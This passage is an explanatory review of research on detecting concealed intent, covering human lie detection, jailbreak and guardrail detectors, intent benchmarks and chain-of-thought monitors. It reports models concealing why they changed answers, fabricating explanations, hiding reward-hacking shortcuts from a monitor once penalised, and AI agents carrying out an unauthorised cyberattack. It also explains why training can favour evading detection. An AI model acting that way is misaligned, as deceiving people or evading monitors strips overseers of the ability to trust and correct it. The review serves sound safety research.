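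One truth teller wrote about taking a 16-month-old daughter to a weekly swimming class, where the children blow bubbles and practise with floats. The liar who wrote about the same activity described taking an eight-year-old early on Saturday, when the pool is quieter, and added that the child is up at five watching cartoons anyway. Most readers would probably find the second account at least as convincing.

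A classifier that used word counts was right about 69% of the statements held back for testing. People who read the same statements were right 50% of the time:

| Who judged | Accuracy | Lies recognised | Truths recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People who could overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People who could adjust its score slightly | 67% | 60% | 74% |

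Kleinberg and Verschuere hoped that people would notice implausible details that a word count misses, such as a traveller's plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which isn't on the network. Instead, people mostly moved the classifier's scores towards "truthful", and moved them further for lies than for truths. Their changes did not help even where the classifier was unsure. However, the judges knew nothing about research on lying, and the activities were personal, so a stranger couldn't easily tell which details were odd.

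In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a classifier can recognise lies about plans after learning from other lies. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, on 2,500 true and false opinions and 5,506 real and invented memories, then tested it on the same 1,640 statements about plans. Its accuracy was between 55% and 56%, depending on the size of the model, while calling every statement a lie would have been right 52% of the time.

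When the model trained on plans, it reached about 71.5%. The loss of 16 points is more than three times the average loss on new data in Loconte and colleagues' later meta-analysis. The differences in wording between lies and truths help to explain why it was so large:

| Feature | Opinions | Memories | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Truths longer | Truths longer | Lies longer |
| Concrete words | More in lies | More in truths | More in truths |
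| References to oneself | More in truths | More in lies | More in lies |
| Words about thinking | More in truths | More in lies | More in lies |

Plans resemble memories and differ from opinions in the three features other than length. A classifier trained only on memories might therefore transfer better to plans, but the researchers did not test one. A model they trained on all three kinds of statement classified 72% of the plans correctly. So one model can learn several kinds of lie if it has labelled examples of each, but labelled examples of plans with a harmful purpose are scarce. FLAN-T5 is also much smaller than current models, although the larger of the two versions tested transferred no better than the smaller.

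### Smugglers and airport screening

Security staff often have to pick out suspicious people before anyone speaks, so some of the research closest to practice is about behaviour. In *Detecting smugglers*, Mann, Deeb and colleagues (2020) sent 52 people on a ferry crossing in one experiment and 60 in another, and had half of them smuggle an object. The smugglers later reported having felt more nervous than the others.

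The smugglers' nervousness did little to help observers identify them. CREST's *How does a smuggler behave* reports no consistent behavioural cues in video footage. Some smugglers sat among other passengers and some sat apart, and some looked at everyone while others avoided all eye contact. People who watched the videos identified the smugglers with 48% accuracy. How anxious smugglers felt was related to how anxious they were in general, so observers who look for nervousness may mostly pick out people who are generally anxious.

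Brennen and Magnussen (2020), in *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, add that paying attention to signs of nervousness lowered observers' accuracy to below chance. They also discuss SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), an airport programme meant to identify possible terrorists by their behaviour, and conclude that such programmes have failed scientific tests. This conclusion is about behaviour, so it doesn't rule out screening passengers by what they say.

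But verbal screening would have problems too. Suppose an airport used a classifier as good as the one for weekly plans, and one passenger in 10,000 was lying about their trip. For every 10,000 passengers, it would flag about 4,000 honest ones and have a 24% chance of missing the liar. Even a liar it caught might have no harmful plan, like the man who invented a conference to hide an affair.

### Spies on a hiring committee

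In most of these experiments, people conceal a plan by telling a false story about it. In *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations*, Dunbar, Burgoon and colleagues (2023) studied people pursuing a hidden aim through ordinary work, which is closer to Marcus's requests. They put 109 students into 22 groups, each acting as a hiring committee on a video call. Two members of each group were spies for a competitor, and won a bonus if the committee chose one of the two worst candidates. The spies could lie about how their candidate had done in an interview, or just emphasise the candidate's strengths.

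The spies won in half of the groups. Afterwards, the other members rated the spies as slightly less trustworthy than they rated each other (3.67 against 3.92 on a five-point scale, an effect size of about 0.5). This difference came from the groups in which the spies lost, and it was not significant in the groups where they won. Members could see and hear each other, so the ratings may reflect faces and voices as well as words.

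The words alone did very little to distinguish spies from honest members. Of six measures of language, including the number of words, hedging and the use of "we", only complexity differed between the two groups. The spies' language was more complex, whereas theories of mental effort predict that lies will be simpler. With six measures, there is about a one in six chance that at least one would differ this much by luck. The best combination of measures classified 63.6% of the members correctly, but calling everyone honest would have been right 60% of the time. Even this small gain is doubtful, because the researchers tried every combination and reported the best.

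Dunbar and colleagues suggest that the conversation as a whole was more revealing, because spies tended to echo other people's opinions and let others change the subject. But spies made 63 of the 172 changes of direction (37%) and were 40% of the members, so they held back hardly more than anyone else. In seven of the eight groups whose conversations the researchers analysed and where the spies failed, a spy was the first to steer the discussion towards a bad candidate. Successful spies more often waited for someone else to do it. With so few groups, this difference is only a clue for further research.

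### Falsity and harm

Most cues to lies about the past do not reliably reveal lies about plans. The amount of detail did not distinguish liars from truth-tellers in most experiments, the finding on references to time failed to replicate, and mentions of people and places differed in the opposite of the expected direction. A concrete account of how someone will carry out a plan is the most promising remaining cue because it appeared in several studies, but it is weak. Plausibility distinguished liars from truth-tellers in some experiments but not in others.

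Even a reliable cue to false plans might not be a cue to harmful ones. The table shows what each experiment compared:

| Experiment | Evidence | Deceptive participants | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover agents | Words | Lied about delivering a package | Told the truth about the same delivery |
| Weekend and weekly plans | Words | Invented a harmless activity | Described a real one |
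| Shopping mall | Words | Planned to leave "illegal" material, and said they were shopping | Planned to shop |
| Network computer | Words | Planned to install a virus, and told a cover story | Planned to install a harmless program |
| Ferry crossing | Behaviour | Smuggled an object | Smuggled nothing |
| Hiring committee | Words, and ratings from a video call | Promoted a bad candidate | Looked for a good one |

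Nobody in the first two rows intended any harm, so any differences must come from the lying. The undercover agents had the same mission in mind when they lied as when they told the truth. In the other experiments, harmful intent and concealment always went together. If the students with the memory stick gave shorter answers about their planning, the cause could be either their intent to do something wrong or the fact that they had never planned a shopping trip. The second explanation is simpler, and it would apply equally to someone hiding a harmless plan, such as a surprise party.

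*Psyosphere*, a paper about tracking people's movements by GPS, suggests why harmful intent itself might produce detectable signs. People who intend harm expect others to stop them, and the risk of discovery may make them anxious and watchful. The theory therefore predicts signs of fear, but many harmless secrets are also frightening to keep. The passenger with the affair, for example, risks discovery too.

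To separate harm from falsity, researchers would also need to test people who lie about a harmless plan and people who say only true things about a harmful one. None of these experiments had both groups. The closest comparison again concerns behaviour. *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, a review of research on spotting threats from the way people move, describes a study in which observers tried to tell whether someone was concealing a firearm, an unstable device or a handkerchief. All three objects were hidden, but they differed in how dangerous they were. Both police and untrained observers judged poorly.

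## Tests on disguised harmful requests

A guardrail is a classifier that flags harmful requests to an AI system or harmful answers from it. It may flag a request because the topic is dangerous, such as explosives. It may also detect a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety rules, often using a template that people share and reuse. Or it may flag a request because there is evidence of what the user intends to do with the answer.

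A guardrail does something like lie detection only when it tries to infer the user's purpose. Flagging a question about explosives requires only recognising its openly stated topic, and recognising a familiar template is closer to filtering spam than to judging whether somebody is lying. Marcus, the founder who wanted to keep a payment from his investors, mentioned no dangerous topic and used no template, so a guardrail could have stopped him only by inferring why he wanted the spreadsheet changed.

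Researchers often use "malicious intent" to describe dangerous topics and jailbreaks as well as actual plans to do harm. A detector can therefore score well on a test of "malicious intent" without being able to tell what anyone is planning.

### Dangerous words and known templates

Guardrails that react to topics make mistakes when an innocent request sounds dangerous. Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, give the example of someone asking a music app for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed", which a guardrail may flag if it doesn't recognize the song title. Their detector, built at Apple, looks up similar requests with known labels before classifying a new one. That should help with song titles, but it adds no information about the user.

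Jailbreak detectors rely more on wording. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts. A simple detector that counted words, much like the classifier for hotel reviews, classified 88.7% of prompts correctly and missed 15% of the jailbreaks. The best, a fine-tuned BERT (a small language model), classified 98.4% correctly and missed 1.7% of the jailbreaks.

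Jailbreaks often mention OpenAI, developers, ethics and guidelines, according to a separate keyword analysis. This makes sense, because someone trying to talk a model out of its rules usually has to mention them. But these keywords don't help detect requests that serve a harmful purpose without mentioning the rules.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested the BERT detector on unfamiliar jailbreaks by leaving one type out of the training data at a time. It missed none of the jailbreaks of two types, 4% of two others, and 8% of the type least like the rest. Even 8% is a good result, but the test may have been too easy. Another classifier had sorted most of the jailbreaks by type and was a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of each left-out type may well have stayed in the training data.

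In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) set a harder test by leaving out whole datasets. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 sources and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. He measured their performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

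In ordinary cross-validation, where every source contributes to both training and testing, a probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin tested it on sources it had never seen, the AUC fell to 0.912. If the scores for the two classes form bell curves of equal width, accuracy on an even mix of the classes would fall from about 97% to 83%. Three other models had similar or larger drops. Some sources were much harder than average. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, accuracy was 43% or 65%, depending on where in the text the probe read the model's activity.

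The cause is the same as in the hotel reviews. Most of the sources contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe could usually label a prompt correctly by recognising its source. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. He also removed one dataset, retrained the detectors, and compared the weight they gave each feature of the model's activity before and after. A feature that reflects a real property of attacks should keep its weight. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features did not, which suggests that their usefulness depended on particular datasets.

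Even 83% would beat most methods of detecting human lies. But Fomin's malicious prompts were harmful requests, jailbreaks, and attempts to hijack an AI system or extract its hidden instructions. Such prompts usually contain detectable signs of bad intent, while an ordinary-looking request from someone with a bad purpose may not.

### Students who went off task

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, studied a setting with more ordinary language. Medical students used a platform called 2-Sigma to practise interviewing patients played by a language model, and some of them tried to take the simulation off course. The data contain 158 conversations with 2,302 prompts. Two people labelled each prompt as a jailbreak or not, and six rated it on four features:

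- professionalism
- relevance to medicine
- ethical behaviour, from dangerous to safe
- how much it distracted from the consultation

The researchers trained language models to predict these ratings from the text, then trained classifiers to detect jailbreaks from the four predicted ratings alone. The best classifier correctly classified 90.0% of the 281 prompts in 11 conversations held back for testing. Its reported error rates imply that it caught 50 of 61 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 17 of the 220 other prompts. Labeling every prompt harmless would have been correct for 78% of them. With human ratings instead of predicted ones, the best accuracy was 94.3%.

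These features are signs of off-task behaviour, and there is little reason to treat them as cues to deception, since a student who jokes or swears at a simulated patient isn't hiding anything. Nguyen and colleagues define a jailbreak as a decline in professionalism, relevance, ethical behaviour or fit with the context while a user tries to steer the model. The four features measure nearly the same things, so they were almost bound to predict the label.

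The detector's errors fit this explanation. It flagged "YEH LET'S GET BUSY SON", which the annotators had considered harmless, and missed a question about whether the patient had any clowns in the family. It also missed students who politely asked the model for answers they were supposed to work out themselves. These are the study's closest cases to a disguised request, because the students' purpose broke the rules but their wording was professional and relevant. The researchers suggest tracking how risk develops over a whole conversation, which might help with such cases.

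Nguyen and colleagues did not apply CBCA, Reality Monitoring or the verifiability approach to the students' prompts, nor did Hawkins and colleagues or Fomin apply them to theirs. These methods score a person's account, and a typical request doesn't contain one.

### Weighing two readings

Someone asks how a particular lock works. They may be locked out of their own shed, or they may be planning a burglary. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a guardrail called ARBITER to consider both kinds of explanation before it decides. It works in four steps:

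1. It writes the strongest case that the request is harmless, in a sentence or so.
2. It writes the strongest case that the request is harmful, at the same length.
3. It compares the two and picks the one that the request supports better.
4. It labels the request safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", it also lists the words in the request that led to it.

ARBITER caught 96% of the jailbreaks in a collection it had not trained on, and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the harmless prompts in that test. It flagged only 4.8% of innocent requests that contained alarming words, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

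Its errors varied much more across three general collections of prompts. Islam and his colleagues trained a version of ARBITER on each collection and tested every version on all three:

| Trained on | Errors on AEGIS 2.0 | Errors on WildGuardMix | Errors on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 13.5% false alarms, 14.0% missed | 12.3% false alarms, 15.5% missed | 3.0% false alarms, 22.1% missed |
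| WildGuardMix | 38.5% false alarms, 7.8% missed | 6.2% false alarms, 13.7% missed | 5.2% false alarms, 12.2% missed |
| ToxicChat | 12.6% false alarms, 26.1% missed | 6.7% false alarms, 36.3% missed | 2.3% false alarms, 9.7% missed |

The same guardrail can thus flag one in 16 harmless prompts in one collection and more than one in three in another. The people who labelled the collections may have used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

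Most of ARBITER's improvement seems to come from its training rather than from its weighing of both readings. Islam and colleagues changed the training to give the final label more weight than the reasoning. With standard training, a version that wrote out both readings did worse than one with no reasoning in eight of nine comparisons. With the new training, it beat a version that reasoned in the ordinary way in seven of nine, usually by less than 1.5 points on the F1 scale of 0 to 100. ARBITER also takes about ten times as long per request as a guardrail that doesn't reason.

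Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-Guard*, compare a request with plainer versions of itself. A language model restates the request five times, keeping the objective but dropping unnecessary background. Four other models then rate the original and each restatement for risk from 0 to 10, and SRD-Guard averages their ratings. It blocks the request if any version scores 6 or more, and lets it through unchanged if every version scores below 3. In between, it calculates

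Δ = average risk of the restatements − risk of the original

If Δ is above zero, the original wording made the request look safer than it was. SRD-Guard then passes the riskiest restatement to the main model with a warning. Otherwise it passes on the original, also with a warning.

The researchers tested this on 300 harmful requests disguised with three known jailbreak methods. SRD-Guard prevented harmful answers in 91% of cases on average when it protected a model with little safety training, and in every case when it protected DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the restatements, these figures fell to 51% and 65%. The two protected models refused 8% and 12% of a set of harmless but sensitive requests, only about two percentage points more than without SRD-Guard.

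An older defence called Intention Analysis has the model first work out the user's underlying intention. In the same tests, it led the models to refuse 46% and 38% of the harmless requests, far more than the defence that compares the risk of different wordings.

Wang and colleagues admit that no clear linguistic boundary separates genuine background from a disguise. Their method can reveal what a request asks for when the wording obscures it, but not what the user will do with the answer. Marcus's request, restated plainly, would be to delete a line from a spreadsheet, which sounds as harmless as the original.

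### One task with three intents

To find out whether models respond to intent or just to topic, researchers need requests that differ only in intent. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark in *OpenSafeIntent*. It has 115 sets of prompts, each about a single task. Each set contains a benign prompt, a malicious prompt, and a dual-use prompt with four paraphrases. The answer to a dual-use prompt could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

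GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the versions in each set matched in topic, difficulty and level of detail. Four students then reviewed the prompts and judged that all of the benign and malicious ones, and 98% of the dual-use ones, fit their intended category.

That agreement also shows that the benchmark doesn't test the detection of hidden intent. Claude classified every prompt's intent from its text, and the researchers rewrote or discarded any set in which a classification didn't match the intended label. Claude would have classified a well-disguised malicious prompt as dual-use or benign, so its set would have been rewritten or discarded. The remaining malicious prompts are plainly harmful. The dual-use prompts have no hidden intent either, because nobody who planned to use the answers wrote them. Each comes with a note describing one plausible good use and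 one plausible bad one.

OpenSafeIntent measures how well a model adjusts its help when the intent is visible or the request is ambiguous. Uppaal and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and gave unsafe answers 0. The twenty models they tested had trouble adjusting, averaging 0.42. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56.

The most striking result came from the paraphrases, which changed the wording of a dual-use prompt but kept its meaning. A model that responded to meaning should have treated all five versions alike. On average, models answered every version safely in 53% of the sets and every version unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, changing only the wording changed whether the answer was safe.

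Some unsafe answers came from models that could recognise the risk. When the researchers showed a model only the prompt and asked which kind of answer would be appropriate, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had earlier answered the same prompt unsafely. GPT-5.4 did this more often than most models. A better detector would not fix these failures, because the model could already recognise that the request called for care.

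### The same words from different people

Suppose a fraud investigator and a fraudster use exactly the same words to ask a model how an invoice scam works. A program that reads only the request has to give both the same score, so it will either flag the investigator or miss the fraudster. No amount of training can change that.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, created 45 examples of this situation for a study of how people react to refusals. One request is "Can you share some classic jokes that stood the test of time". In one version, the user is a humorist collecting material for a light-hearted book, and in the other, the user wants jokes to turn against particular groups. The researchers kept only pairs in which at least five of six people agreed about the motives, so the difference in intent is clear to people who know the background. A detector that saw only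 the requests would give the same answer for both versions of each one, so it would be right in exactly 45 of the 90 cases.

Real requests are seldom identical, and some wordings may be more common among people who intend harm. Bayes' theorem gives the most that a guardrail can learn from this:

odds of harm after reading = odds of harm before reading × (chance that a harmful user sends these words ÷ chance that a harmless user sends them)

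If both kinds of user are equally likely to send the words, the ratio is 1 and the request gives no evidence about which kind sent it. Suppose instead that one user in 1,000 is a fraudster, and that fraudsters are 50 times as likely as others to send a particular request. The odds that the sender is a fraudster rise from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 5%. This request is riskier than most, but about 19 in 20 of the people who send it are harmless.

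A ratio of 50 is also generous for subtle wording cues. If liars score 0.26 standard deviations higher than truth tellers on a cue, a typical difference for counts of words, even a score two standard deviations above the truth tellers' average is only about 1.6 times as likely to come from a liar as from a truth teller.

The argument applies only to the input the guardrail receives. An investigator and a fraudster who send the same message today may have asked very different things last week or uploaded different files. Those differences can distinguish them, and their answers to a follow-up question might too.

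### One harmful request in a thousand

Even when harmful and harmless requests differ in wording, a guardrail has to find the harmful ones among a great many others. Nobody knows how common disguised harmful requests are, partly because the best disguised ones look ordinary. Suppose they are one request in 1,000, and a detector correctly classifies 74.4% of them and 74.4% of harmless requests, matching the average accuracy of automated classifiers of human lies.

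A million requests then include 1,000 harmful ones. The detector catches 744 of them and misses 256. It also wrongly flags 255,744 of the 999,000 harmless requests (25.6%). Only about one in 345 of its 256,488 flags is correct.

ARBITER's error rates allow a comparison with a real guardrail. The table applies two of its results to the same million requests:

| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Missed | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags |
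|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.4% accuracy on both kinds | 744 | 256 | 255,744 | 1 in 345 |
| ARBITER's error rates on jailbreaks | 962 | 38 | 76,124 | 1 in 80 |
| ARBITER's lowest false-alarm rate | 903 | 97 | 22,677 | 1 in 26 |

The last two rows are optimistic for disguised requests, because ARBITER was tested on prompts that people could recognise as harmful from the text. Even at its lowest false-alarm rate, 25 of every 26 people it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

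A detector that caught 744 harmful requests could wrongly flag no more than 744 harmless ones, or about one in 1,340, for at least half of its flags to be correct. A company could still use a much weaker detector to choose which requests to check further, provided the check is cheap and doesn't inconvenience the user. If the company instead refused every request that the weaker detector flagged, it would stop three-quarters of the harmful requests but also turn away a quarter of the harmless ones.

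### Limiting the answer

A model that can't tell who is asking can still control what it gives them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied this idea in safe completion, a training method they introduced in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was harmful and then either answer it fully or refuse. The researchers show how fragile this was with two prompts that asked for the same technical information in slightly different words. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other.

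Safe completion judges the answer instead. During training, one model scores each answer for safety (s) and another scores it for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

For example, a full answer to a dual-use question, including dangerous detail, might have h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous steps might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. (These scores are invented.) The model learns to give the general explanation to both the investigator and the fraudster.

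Intent still matters when the user reveals it. Under OpenAI's policy, a model should refuse someone who says they want to hurt people, even if it would give the same information to anyone else. Recognizing stated intent is much easier than detecting concealed intent.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5, which was trained with safe completion, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, they trained another pair of models that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on other prompts. Human reviewers found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

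The remaining failures were also less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the reviewers came from outside the company and didn't know which model wrote each answer.

On their dual-use prompts, Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers, which stayed on the topic but avoided specifics, were unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than direct answers (52%). Even without instructions, an explanation can point out a weak spot or a useful mechanism. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task, and then helped with that task in detail, were unsafe only 19% of the time. Models may have given general answers to the riskier prompts, which would make this strategy look worse than it is. The automated grader also rated harm on dual-use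 prompts lower than people did, so the true rates could be higher.

Withholding details can also hurt harmless users, such as an investigator who may need them. Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to imagine having a good or bad motive and then rate a chatbot's response. General information without actionable detail drew less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal, and the imagined motive barely affected the ratings. But the general answers in their study were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything was being withheld. GPT-5's example answer is open about what it won't provide, which is more honest and might annoy people more.

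Limiting the answer works best when the information itself is dangerous. It would have done little to make Marcus's reply to the investor less harmful, because the harm came from what the reply left out.

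## Tests on deceptive model reasoning

Suppose an online shop's AI assistant has product notes that list a fault in a heater, whose switch sometimes sticks. A customer asks whether the heater has any known faults, and the assistant replies that there are none. How hard this lie is to catch depends on what the assistant wrote before replying.

The model's reasoning might include the sentence "If I mention the switch she won't buy it, so I'll say there are no faults," which would reveal the deception to anyone who read it. The reasoning might instead discuss the heater's good reviews and never mention the switch. Or there might be no reasoning to read, because the model answered without any or because the company that runs it keeps it private. Someone who has only the reasoning about reviews, or only the answer, is in much the same position as someone judging a stranger's alibi. They need either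 to find a sign of lying in the text or to check the product notes.

### Reasoning that states the plan

A reasoning monitor is a system, usually another language model, that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Misconduct is easiest to detect when the reasoning contains the plan, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the key was "to intervene subtly".

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, measured how often a monitor succeeds when the model has an explicit reason to hide something. They gave seven reasoning models four kinds of task: choosing between two everyday options, rating things from 1 to 10, answering hard multiple-choice questions, and writing code with a free choice of software library. They recorded each model's usual answer, then repeated the task with a nudge, an irrelevant detail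 that pushed the model towards a different answer. For a flight booking, the nudge might be criticism of one airline's labour practices. In the explicit version, the user told the model to act on this detail and conceal that it had done so.

A monitor based on GPT-5 detected the nudge's influence in 60% to 94% of the answers that changed, depending on the task. The models often repeated the instruction in their reasoning even though they were told not to mention it. The real reason was almost certainly available to them, because it was in the prompt. But the researchers told the monitor exactly which nudge to look for, and a company watching for misconduct in general would not have that information.

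Reading plans may also have practical value outside experiments. After AI agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in what people call the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite this as a reason to keep reasoning readable. They list five conditions for a monitor to be useful:

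- The model writes out its reasoning, and needs to do so for complex tasks.
- The reasoning is in language that people can read.
- It matches the computation that produced the answer.
- The monitor recognises harmful behaviour when the reasoning reveals it.
- The reasoning tells the monitor more than the model's actions alone would.

Recent models meet these conditions less well than earlier ones. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative.

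### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Duzan and Cooper Stickland ran an implicit version of the same tasks with the same nudges, where the detail was mentioned in passing and nobody asked the model to hide anything. For example, a patient in a medical triage task might mention that Mercury is in retrograde, or the model might learn that an essay's author is the grader's boss. In the multiple-choice task, the nudge was a set of worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position.

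These details still changed the models' answers, but the monitor noticed much less often. Its detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower than in the explicit version on two of the four tasks, and 11 points lower on a third. On the fourth, a coding task, the rate was about the same because the monitor caught nearly all of the changes in both versions. When the monitor missed a change, the model's reasoning typically justified the new answer with reasonable considerations such as price or convenience, which an unbiased model would also mention.

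When Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested the everyday choices with system prompts that developers might add to reduce bias, detection fell from an already low 16% to 5%, though the nudges still influenced the answers.

Detection improved when the models had to reason through several steps to use the nudge. In one variant, the researchers replaced a simple statement about an airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, so that a model could connect the airline to a wage dispute only by linking one company to the next. Writing out those links gave the monitor more evidence, and the share of changed answers it caught in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%.

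It's doubtful that the implicit cases are deception. Comparing answers with and without the remark established that the remark changed the answer, but not that the model knew this. A manager who marks down a job applicant for an irrelevant reason may sincerely believe that the applicant's experience was the problem, and nobody would expect to find signs of lying in what the manager writes. The comparison would reveal the influence whether the model was sincere or dishonest, but it requires running the task twice, which a monitor with a single transcript can't do.

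### Explanations that hide the reason

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning to change their answers, then asked the models to explain those answers. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the list of scientists. The inserted text gave a reason to leave that item out, written as though the model had produced it. An extreme reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. A plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

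They collected 45,000 lists from three models, 15,000 of them without an inserted reason. Without one, the expected item appeared more than 99% of the time. With one, it usually disappeared, so the models' reasoning did affect their answers. The researchers then asked why the item was missing:

| Model | Kept the item (extreme reason) | Kept the item (plausible reason) | Acknowledged the extreme reason | Acknowledged the plausible reason |
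|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

Models that did not acknowledge the inserted reason usually made up a more respectable one, for instance that Einstein overshadowed other scientists who also deserved a mention. A reader would have found the real cause at once in the original reasoning, but with only the later explanation would have had to recognise an ordinary remark about the history of science as a fabrication.

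The low rates for extreme reasons are hard to explain by ignorance alone. Qwen3-235B acknowledged plausible reasons 71% of the time, so it could evidently use the inserted text when explaining its answer, but it acknowledged extreme ones only 18% of the time. Hao and colleagues also found strong patterns of internal activity associated with deception and flattery while the models made up explanations. This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that a model believed its explanation was false. The models also hadn't written the inserted sentences, so they might have treated a rant about humans as a mistake to ignore.

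The figures for DeepSeek-R1 may also be too low. The paper describes the follow-up question in one place as going only to models that had dropped the item, and in another as going to all 30,000 samples with an inserted reason. If it went to all of them, many of DeepSeek-R1's answers were to a question that made no sense, because Einstein was on its list. Counting only the lists without the expected item could then raise its rate for plausible reasons from 35% to as much as 63%, but its rate for extreme reasons would still be at most 7%.

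Follow-up questions can still help a monitor that reads both the model's reply and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a monitor performed better when given this additional reasoning. Police interviewers also learn more by asking further questions, but they can't read what a suspect was thinking while he answered.

### When a cue becomes a training target

If reasoning can reveal misconduct, a company might be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions it. Google did this by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the job properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. During the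 run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), says that features of the solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26% while the words became rarer. Anyone counting the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, including 11 silent ones, there were 126 at the end, including 46 silent ones.

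This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. However, in a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model went on discussing shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop discussing them in the first run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

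The incentive behind this is simple. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Say that a shortcut adds b to the reward, that the monitor catches it with probability p, and that getting caught costs c. Then

expected gain from the shortcut = b − pc

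With b = 1 and c = 2, a shortcut has an expected gain of −0.6 if the monitor catches 80% of shortcuts, and +0.4 if it catches only 30%. Training can therefore raise the reward in two ways: the model can stop taking shortcuts, or the detection rate p can fall because the model no longer produces whatever the monitor was responding to. The formula doesn't favour the first over the second. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the problem, since further training can improve the agent's ability to avoid detection.

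The same argument applies to any verbal cue. If researchers found that deceptive answers contained less detail than honest ones, they could use this to check a model that had never been rewarded for detail. Once they rewarded detail in training, the model would learn to supply it, whether true or not, and the cue would stop separating honest answers from deceptive ones. Liars who learn the CBCA criteria similarly add times and conversations to invented stories, but they have to remember what to add, while training changes the model's habits directly. A company that wants a cue to stay informative should therefore use it only to measure deception, not to reward the model.

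### Training reasoning to be more informative

Training can also improve reasoning as evidence, if the reward doesn't depend on what a monitor thinks of it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded reasoning for how much it reveals about the answer that follows. For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each with an answer. The reward for one piece is

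reward = (1 ÷ length of answer) × log(chance of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ average chance of that answer after all the pieces)

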